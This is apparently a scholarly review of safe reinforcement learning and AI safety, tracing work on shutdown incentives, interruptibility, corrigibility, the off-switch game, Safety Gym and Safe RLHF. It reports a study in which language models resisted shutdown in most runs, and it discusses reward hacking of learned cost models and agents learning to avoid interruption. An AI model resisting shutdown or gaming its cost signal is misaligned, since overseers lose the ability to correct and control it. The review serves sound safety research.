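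The omission was reasonable given the machines these researchers studied. The turbine controller of Hans and colleagues could adjust only the fuel supply, and Geibel and Wysotzki's tank controller could adjust only the outflow. Neither had an action that affected its operators, so neither could take such a detour. The example above is an ordinary MDP, and any of these researchers could have written it down if it had been relevant to their machines.

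The concern was older. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 1951 radio address in which Alan Turing imagined keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". It also cites Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008, the year of the turbine paper, that a robot would probably need to preserve itself to achieve whatever goal it has.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, examined how common the incentive to avoid shutdown might be. They considered a new situation where an agent can either shut down or move to states it can keep revisiting. If a reward function makes shutting down the best choice, swapping the off state's reward with that of one of the other states means shutting down is no longer best, provided the agent gives enough weight to the future. With 99 such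 states, and every version of the reward equally likely, shutting down is best in at most 1% of cases.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption that every version is equally likely. He argues that an agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, and that it may generalize what it has learned about requests to stop in the same way. This is a fair objection to the 1% figure, but it holds only if training includes such requests.

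Unlike a turbine controller, a language model that can run commands can affect whether it is shut down. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, resistance disappeared in three models once the instructions explained how to comply. Much of the resistance therefore seems to have occurred because the instructions didn't make clear which order took priority, although the models' default was to finish the task.

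### Learning as if nobody had interfered

People may also stop an agent briefly and repeatedly while it is still learning, and the agent may learn to avoid the places where this happens. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. Leaving aside the time it takes to go out, the outdoor job then earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The designer wanted it to prefer the outdoor job, and nobody intended the rescues to change the task.

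Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its environment. During the interruption, a separate policy chooses the agent's actions, much as the backup controller did for the turbine. The effect on learning depends on the update rule. Q-learning always uses the value of the best action in the next state, whichever action the agent takes there. A related method, Sarsa, uses the value of the action the agent takes next. Suppose the reward for a step is 1, γ is 0.9, the best next action is worth 10 and the operator forces one worth 0. Q-learning moves its estimate towards 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, as if nobody had interfered. Sarsa moves its estimate towards 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, so it learns to avoid whatever led up to the interruption.

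Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning still learns the policy that would be best without interruptions, and that Sarsa in general does not. They also corrected Sarsa by making it learn from an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one forced by the interruption.

However, Q-learning would still take the detour in the first example, because the stop was part of the environment and half the time the next state was one where every action is worth 0. Protection therefore depends on both the learning rule and how the designer represents the stop.

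The proof assumes that the reward is correct and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The second assumption excludes irreversible damage, which is when people most need a switch. The switch also can't work every time at first, because an agent that is always interrupted in some state may never learn what it could do there. One schedule that meets the proof's conditions caps the chance that an interruption takes effect at 1 − 1/√n after n visits to a state. The cap is 90% after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000, so an operator could press the switch in an emergency early in training and get no response.

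Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust the policy directly can be made safe to interrupt. A2C, one such method, learned to resist interruption in Leike and colleagues' off-switch environment, while Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, did not.

### Cooperating with correction

An agent that can plan ahead may act on stops that have not happened yet. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist. As Thorstad lists their requirements, a corrigible agent

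- tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers;
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

One of the ideas they examined was indifference. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) had introduced it with the example of an AI whose overseers hold a detonator. When the agent is stopped, the designer gives it exactly the reward it would otherwise have earned. In the first example that reward is 10, so carrying on is worth 10 whether or not the operator intervenes. The detour is still worth only 9, so the agent no longer takes it.

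But suppose the button is broken and repairing it takes one step that earns nothing. Repairing it is worth 9 and ignoring the fault is worth 10, so the agent leaves the button broken, which violates the third requirement. Compensation makes the agent behave as if nobody could ever stop it, so it has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal had met all their requirements, and called the problem "wide-open".

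*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) instead proposes making shutdown the agent's goal, which it earns by doing useful work. Such an agent resembles the one that loses a unit at every step. Goldstein and Robinson see this as a tripwire, because an agent that worked out how to escape human control would shut itself down instead of doing harm. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an agent would have an incentive to manipulate people into stopping it. Goldstein and Robinson consider that problem less serious, but the designer would be deliberately creating the same incentive that appears in the right-hand column of the table.

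### Deferring to someone who may know better

In the first example the operator's decision was random, so it gave the agent no information about the quality of its work. "The Off-Switch Game", by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, makes the person's decision informative. A robot is considering an action with value U to a person. Its goal is to maximise that value, but it is uncertain what U is. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it.

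Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that U is +10 and a 40% chance that it is −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the person knows U and always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person blocks the action when U is −10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

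Real people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 10 × (0.6 − e), which is better than acting only if e is below 40%. The limit becomes stricter as the robot grows more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Error rate below which it waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2 | 40% |
| 95% | 9 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 0.1% |

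When the stakes are equal, the robot defers only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it expects to make by acting alone. A robot that is completely certain defers only to a person who never makes mistakes. This is reasonable in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is 99.9% sure of itself and has badly misjudged what people want would treat a competent operator like the toddler.

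Too much uncertainty is also a problem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) notes that a very uncertain robot asks so often that it is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are only partly rational, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, though the table shows that uncertainty is not always enough.

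*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman et al., 2024) raises a more basic objection. The robot has to start with the goal of maximising the person's utility, and giving it that goal seems to require solving the larger problem of aligning AI systems with what people want. The game is still useful for a robot that has the right goal but lacks some fact the person knows, though it offers much less protection against a robot with the wrong goal.

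### No preference about when to stop

Thornley and colleagues want a safeguard that works even if an agent's goals are wrong. Their agent should have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. They define preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one run to another if it always chooses the first, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random.

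To train this, they have the agent repeat the same small task in a series of rounds that it can't tell apart. In round i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose a run of the same length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could collect in a run of that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long run in round 1 has its reward multiplied by 0.95 if it does so again in round 2, and by 1.05 if it switches. It can't alternate, because it doesn't know which round it is in. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as that length allows.

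In the main test world, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. Ordinary agents learned to press it almost every time, and the specially trained agents learned to press it about half the time.

Thornley and colleagues respond to the worry that an agent that chooses at random whether to delay its own shutdown is unsafe. They argue that in the real world an agent can usually only change the odds of being stopped, and that an agent with no preference about how long it runs should never give up reward to do so. Suppose that the detour in the first example reduces the chance of a stop from 50% to 1%. An ordinary agent takes it, because its expected return rises from 5 to 8.9. A neutral agent compares its options separately for each length of run. If someone stops it at the start, it earns 0 either way, and if nobody does, it earns 9 with the detour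 and 10 without, so it declines the detour. Getting from random choice in training to this behaviour requires further assumptions about how advanced agents choose, and Thornley and colleagues call their argument for this step somewhat speculative.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the training to neural networks. In grid worlds they had not seen before, the neutral agents collected 74% of what was available for their chosen length, compared with 67% and 64% for ordinary agents trained with the same two algorithms.

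An updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests the speculative step on two small language models. In one prompt, the model is writing a speech for a mayor. It has a 60% chance of being shut down early, with a draft that scores 4, and a 40% chance of being shut down late, with a draft that scores 9. It can spend time changing the odds to 30% and 70%, but the drafts would then score only 3 and 8. This would raise the average score from 6.0 to 6.5 but lower the score for each shutdown time, so a neutral model should not change the odds.

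| Model | Average probability of changing the odds, before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 | 0.23 |

This is encouraging, because the training prompts involved no odds. But the theory requires a neutral agent never to give up score for a later shutdown, and 0.30 is well above zero. Llama also became less likely to change the odds when doing so would have improved its score for every shutdown time, so it may have partly learned a cruder rule against influencing shutdown.

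Thorstad argues that neutrality about run length sacrifices too much, since people often have good reasons to want a longer run. In Thornley and colleagues' main test world, the best coin is worth 3 in a long run and 2 in a short one, so an ordinary agent collects 3 and a neutral one averages 2.5. If the long run offered 300, the neutral agent would still choose the short run half the time. The reported usefulness scores leave out this loss because they compare each run with the best possible run of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the difference and plan to test whether neutral agents also perform well without that adjustment.

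## How the field's words for safety changed

Geibel wrote about fatal states in 2001. By 2005 he and Wysotzki called them error states, which suits their tank example better, since a liquid level slightly outside its range is not necessarily fatal. They still defined risk as the probability of reaching such a state. In 2008 Hans and colleagues applied the word "fatal" to transitions instead, and asked how an agent could avoid damage while learning.

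The wording of paper titles changed too. Heger, Neuneier and Mihatsch, Geibel, and Law all used "risk" in their titles, a word that in economics often means the spread of possible outcomes. Hans and colleagues used "safe exploration". Perkins and Barto had already used "safe reinforcement learning" in a title in 2002, but García and Fernández made the phrase the name of a subfield in their 2015 survey.

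### What thirty methods meant by risk

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable performance, respect safety constraints, or both. The requirement can apply during learning, during later use, or throughout. The definition covers even a method that has no constraints and only keeps performance from collapsing. It does not specify who writes the constraints or how to check that they are right.

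García and Fernández sort the literature into two branches. The first changes what the agent optimises, for example by planning for the worst case or adding a constraint. The second changes how the agent explores, using either outside knowledge, such as demonstrations and a teacher's advice, or a measure of risk. They acknowledge that the branches overlap, since an agent with a different objective also explores differently.

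This classification separates two methods that both start by labelling some outcomes as disastrous. Geibel and Wysotzki's method is in the optimisation branch, under weighted sums of return and risk. That category describes their algorithm better than it describes the limit the algorithm was meant to enforce. Hans and colleagues' turbine method is in the exploration branch with methods that use a teacher, presumably because its backup controller acts as one.

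The survey also lists 30 methods and gives each one's notion of risk. Grouped by kind, they come to:

| Notion of risk | Number of methods |
| --- | --- |
| A bound or constraint, including the ability to return | 5 |
| Exploring unknown surroundings at the start of learning | 5 |
| Unfamiliar states or low confidence | 4 |
| A person's judgement | 4 |
| The variance or worst case of the return | 3 |
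| Prediction errors (temporal differences) | 3 |
| Labelled states or transitions | 3 |
| An inaccurate model of the environment | 2 |
| Unpredictable outcomes combined with low expected return | 1 |

The three methods based on labels are Geibel and Wysotzki's (error states), Hans and colleagues' (fatal transitions) and Geramifard's from 2012 (constrained states). Adding the five based on bounds or constraints brings the total to only 8 out of 30, so early researchers did not share one framing.

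However, the count probably understates how common the idea was. García and Fernández point out that some of the methods using prior knowledge were not originally designed for dangerous tasks. This seems most likely for the seven methods whose risk is initial exploration or an inaccurate model, and without them the share rises to 8 out of 23. Each method also has only one label, so Geibel's 2006 paper appears only as a floor under the expected return, although it also covered limits on a probability.

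A researcher could use failure states to test a method without building them into it. Several methods in the survey trained an agent to fly a simulated helicopter, with a very large negative reward for crashing. García and Fernández describe many methods, whatever they calculate, as meant to keep the agent away from "catastrophic states". Researchers therefore used failure states more often to describe what could go wrong than to define risk formally.

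García and Fernández regarded the variety of notions of risk as a practical problem. Methods with different notions produce different "safe" policies, so it was difficult to design one benchmark for all of them.

They anticipated some later concerns in their list of open issues. They wanted a measure of risk that would work in any domain, and suggested basing it on how well the agent knows a state, which might help with failures that nobody has listed. They warned that a method that judges danger from the current state may detect it too late to react. They also wanted detection to be automatic, because a human teacher may step in once but not in a very similar situation, or change their mind about what is risky while the agent is learning.

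They mention harm to "external entities" as well as to the agent, but do not discuss how to measure it. Their open issues include neither a wrong reward nor an agent that resists a teacher who takes over. Their description of teaching helps to explain both omissions, because it assumes that the teacher shares the agent's goal of maximising the return. If the reward is what everyone wants, the teacher has no reason to correct it and the agent has little reason to avoid help.

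### Safe exploration becomes one problem in five

A year later, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, organised the subject around accidents. They defined an accident as a case where a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. Under Geibel and Wysotzki's definition, anyone with the list of failure states can check whether a run has failed, whereas recognising an accident requires knowing what the designer intended. Because the newer definition depends on that intention, it can cover a harm that nobody listed, but nobody can calculate the probability of an accident from the model alone.

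Amodei and colleagues divided accidents into five problems according to where the design process goes wrong. Their running example was an office cleaning robot, but the chemical plant works as well:

| Problem | What goes wrong | Example in the plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Side effects | The objective ignores part of the environment | The controller meets its yield target by releasing hot water into a river |
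| Reward hacking | The agent satisfies the objective in a way that defeats its purpose | The controller pumps the same product past the flow meter twice |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the real objective costs too much to do often | A laboratory can test purity only once a week |
| Safe exploration | The agent does damage while learning | The controller tries a new valve setting and bursts a pipe |
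| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | A controller that learned in winter overheats the plant in summer |

The field's terms were not yet fixed in 2016 and 2017. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) uses "scalable supervision" in its abstract and "scalable oversight" in its body. "AI Safety Gridworlds" (Leike et al., 2017) lists eight problems and calls reward hacking "reward gaming". Its list also includes interruption, which "Concrete Problems" mentions only in passing.

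In this scheme, most of what researchers had called safe reinforcement learning became one problem out of five, safe exploration. Amodei and colleagues placed it among the cases where the designer may have written the correct objective but poor data or a poor model causes harm. They called it "arguably the most studied" of the five and referred readers to García and Fernández's survey. They also reviewed the literature on worst cases, variance and the ability to return, and noted that researchers had not yet tested the risk-sensitive methods with deep neural networks.

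They also explained that listing failures works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. For example, the programmers of a robot helicopter can make it climb whenever it is too close to the ground. They thought it unlikely that anyone could program a response to every possible failure for an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation. This is a fair account of the early work, because a designer can list every failure for a tank with one level and two limits.

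In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Dobbe criticized the new categories. They took three of the five problems, found a real case that fitted each definition, and looked for aspects of each case that the existing frameworks did not adequately address. Like a list of failure states, a list of problem types can leave things out.

### A benchmark built on constraints

The older framing soon returned, partly through one of the same people. Dario Amodei had moved from Google Brain to OpenAI by August 2016, when the Future of Life Institute (2016) interviewed him about the paper. OpenAI later announced *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for agents that must respect safety constraints while they train. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the accompanying paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed constrained reinforcement learning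 as the standard formalism for safe exploration.

Ray and colleagues mainly argued, as Geibel and Wysotzki had in 2005, that a designer who sets a penalty cannot tell beforehand how safe the resulting policy will be. They added that a fixed penalty does not ensure safety during training. They also argued that a limit suits safety because there is usually a point beyond which reducing the measured danger makes no useful difference.

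In Safety Gym, one of three simulated robots has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. The environments contain five kinds of hazard:

- areas of floor that the robot should not enter
- fragile vases
- fixed pillars
- wrong buttons
- moving objects called gremlins

By default, each unsafe interaction has a cost of 1 at that step, and the layout changes at random in every episode. Eighteen of the 27 environments have constraints, and the other nine test whether an agent can do the task at all.

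Ray and colleagues measured safety by the cost rate, the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the limit is 25 unsafe steps, a cost rate of 0.025 or less means the average training episode was within the limit. The cost rate includes accidents from the first step of training, whereas Geibel and Wysotzki's limit applied only to the finished policy.

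In the standard evaluation, a step costs 1 if any unsafe interaction occurs and 0 otherwise, so breaking a vase counts the same as running into a gremlin. Geibel and Wysotzki's failure states had the same weakness. In the easier of the two constrained versions of the goal task, one vase is present but hitting it has no cost, so a robot could smash it in every episode and still get a perfect safety score. The harder version does assign a cost to hitting vases, so the formalism can represent this side effect if a designer includes it.

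In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had suggested a different kind of test, using environments with "conceptually distinct pitfalls", both physical and abstract, that followed enough of a pattern for a clever agent to predict a catastrophe and avoid it. Safety Gym's hazards differ in how they move, but the robot should keep away from all of them, and the simulator reports each violation. Safety Gym tests how well an agent obeys a given constraint much better than it tests whether the agent can recognise a new kind of danger.

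Ray and colleagues also simplified the history. Their review of safety definitions leaves out Geibel and cites Hans and colleagues for a definition that "requires humans to label states". Hans and colleagues in fact supplied a threshold on the reward, and whether a state was safe then depended on the turbine's behaviour. Summaries like this may be one reason the early field now looks more uniform than it was.

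By this time, critics of constraints were using the word "alignment". Ray and colleagues define agent alignment as the problem of ensuring that an agent behaves as its user intends. They take the term from a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and colleagues, and note that people had considered forms of the problem for decades. Constrained learning needs a cost function as well as a reward function, so the critics argued that it only moves the alignment problem from one to the other.

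Ray and colleagues replied that an agent can learn a cost from human data, just as it can learn a reward. This answers only part of the objection, because nobody has to write the cost by hand, but the people who provide the data can still overlook a danger. Ray and colleagues also conjectured that costs would transfer better between tasks, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, but their experiments did not test this.

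Safety Gym became a base for other work. *GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, builds on it.

### A cost learned from people

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied constrained learning to language models. In the usual version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A single preference mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, and these can conflict, as when a user asks how to become a serial killer. Dai and colleagues therefore asked people to judge the two separately, and trained a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm.

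The cost is 0 at the boundary between harmless and harmful answers. The model's estimate of the probability that an answer is harmful is

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^(−C))

so a cost of 2 corresponds to about 88% and a cost of −3 to about 5%. Ideally, the language model would maximise the average of R while keeping C at or below 0 for every answer. Dai and colleagues considered this too difficult to guarantee and limited the average instead:

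E(C) + d ≤ 0

where a larger d makes the requirement stricter.

In Geibel and Wysotzki's constraint, the cost was 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so the average cost was the probability of failure. A learned cost, by contrast, can be negative, so very safe answers can offset dangerous ones in the average. If nine answers out of ten have a cost of −3 and the tenth has a cost of 10, the average is −1.7. This satisfies the limit for any d up to 1.7, although the tenth answer is almost certainly harmful.

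Three rounds of training with this method reduced the share of answers to the test questions that people judged harmful from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful than the original. Dai and colleagues compared the first round with training on R − νC for seven fixed values of ν between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well. Like Geibel and Wysotzki, they found it better to specify a limit and let the algorithm find the weight.

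They call the version with fixed weights "reward shaping" and cite Ng and colleagues, which shows how much the term's meaning had changed. Ng and colleagues worked out which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged, whereas subtracting a penalty for harm is meant to change it.

Nobody can list every harmful sentence, but a learned cost model can judge an answer that no person has seen. Dai and colleagues still started from a list of 14 categories of harm, and their annotators marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. An answer that is harmful only in some other way is therefore labeled safe, and the cost model learns from that label. A state missing from Geibel and Wysotzki's list simply adds nothing to the measured risk, whereas a category missing from this list can train the cost model to treat that harm as acceptable. The annotators also ranked pairs of answers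 by harmlessness, which might correct some of these errors.

The boundary is also less certain than the edge of a tank. Annotators agreed with one another on safety 66.53% of the time, compared with 61.65% for a single combined preference, so García and Fernández's worry about inconsistent teachers still applies. The cost model matched the safety labels 95.62% of the time in the first round and about 85% in the next two. From the second round on, researchers added questions that had made the language model misbehave, and these may have been harder to judge.

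Errors in a learned cost matter more than random noise would, because the language model is trained against that cost and may learn to give answers that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless. This is reward hacking, with the cost in place of the reward. Dai and colleagues collected new labels on the current model's answers in each round, which should catch some of these errors. They worked only with single questions and answers, so the cost would not capture harm spread over a long conversation in which each reply is harmless on its own.

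Later researchers kept the basic formulation. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that handle images as well as text, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes the goal as keeping the expected learned cost below a preset threshold. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines an answer as safe if and only if its learned cost is at or below zero, so a harmful answer counts as safe if the cost model wrongly scores it in that range.

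*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several successors, including one that replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee. That method comes from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025). In that paper's plots of the test results, the trained cost model classifies which answers are harmful. The human judgements in Dai and colleagues' evaluation are stronger evidence, because a test that relies on the cost model can show that the training worked as intended but not detect harms that the model misses.

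### Unsafe sets in recent work

Researchers working on robots and grid worlds often still start with a supplied set of unsafe states or actions. In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) say that dividing states into safe and unsafe is common in the field. They assume a function U(s, a) that equals 1 if taking action a in state s could lead directly to an unsafe state. They justify this assumption by arguing that engineers can often specify forbidden actions even when they do not know how the system behaves.

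However, they address a new question, which is how an agent that has learned one task safely can remain safe on it after learning another. They calculate a region of the neural network's parameters within which every policy chooses safe actions on the original task, and keep all later training inside that region. The guarantee depends on U, which covers only one step ahead. An action that leads to what Hans and colleagues call a supercritical state therefore counts as safe unless someone has also marked that state as unsafe.

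*GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar yes-or-no rule for whether each action is permitted in each state. The agent can propose any action, and a separate program replaces a forbidden one with the nearest permitted action.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) starts from a function h(s) that is positive when a state is unsafe and grows with the severity of the harm. If some policy can keep h at or below zero forever, the agent should maximise its reward while doing so. If none can, it should minimise the highest value that h will reach. The second rule fills a gap in the turbine method, whose definitions give no guidance on how to act in a supercritical state.

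They tested this on a humanoid robot that had to stay clear of a person, represented by boxes. After a light push, the robot kept its balance. After a hard one, it gave up its balance and fell away from the boxes. In a walking test, it was safe 99.95% of the time and kept 97% of the reward it earned without the safety system. This is a clear advance on treating every failure as equal, but the designer still has to supply the harm function, so a robot that falls away from the boxes could land on something that no box represents.

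### Why the vocabulary changed

Amodei and colleagues suggested that side effects and reward hacking had received so little study because agents in simpler surroundings are likely to have fewer side effects, and because exploiting a reward in a harmful way may take considerable skill. This fits the machines in the early papers, since a controller that can adjust only a fuel valve has few ways to do either. But it is a conjecture, and it cannot be the whole explanation. Weld and Etzioni had described side effects in 1994, using the examples of a steamroller and a full disk, and by 1998 a simulated bicycle was riding in circles for reward. Researchers could therefore have studied these problems earlier, although more capable agents made them more urgent.

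The evidence that ideas arrived from a different community is more direct. Amodei and colleagues trace side effects to an informal discussion of "low impact agents" by Stuart Armstrong, and describe reward hacking as a generalisation of wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. In a section on other communities, they name the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had both studied very advanced AI, the latter "at a more philosophical level". They thank Laurent Orseau, Victoria Krakovna and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who all worked on interruption, side effects or wrong rewards. These acknowledgements show that the groups were in contact, and the citations show where some of the terms came from, but neither shows why other researchers adopted those terms.

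The evidence about funding is much thinner. The Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the long-term effects of AI, supported "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" through a grant to Paul Christiano, one of its six authors. A single grant is not enough to show that funding changed the field's vocabulary.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, provide the broadest evidence on research communities. They reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, found by November 2023. They mapped which terms appear together in titles and abstracts and found four clusters, one of which is safe reinforcement learning. Papers in that cluster mostly address well-defined mathematical questions, such as convergence, and the control of agents under constraints. Trust, accountability and effects on society belong to a separate, larger cluster. This supports the idea that the older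 framing survived within its own specialty, although the map does not show who reads or cites whom.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also found that the number of papers per year has grown since 2016, and they assume that the spread of deep learning is partly responsible. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" could explain the timing just as well, and the change in vocabulary may also have contributed. Their database search required a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. A paper that referred only to risk and error states would not have matched, so some of the growth could come from researchers using a new word for an old subject. The review also leaves out online forums and most preprints, where much of the discussion of alignment took place.

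The same term can refer to different problems. One of the review's eight types of risk is "system misspecification". Its most cited examples are methods for making a trained model forget data, which have little to do with a reward that fails to express what its designer wanted.

The same difficulty affects opinion surveys. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% of machine-learning researchers thought the field should give AI safety a higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016. The later questionnaire described safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following the operator's intentions. The paper acknowledges that the rise may partly reflect different definitions of safety.
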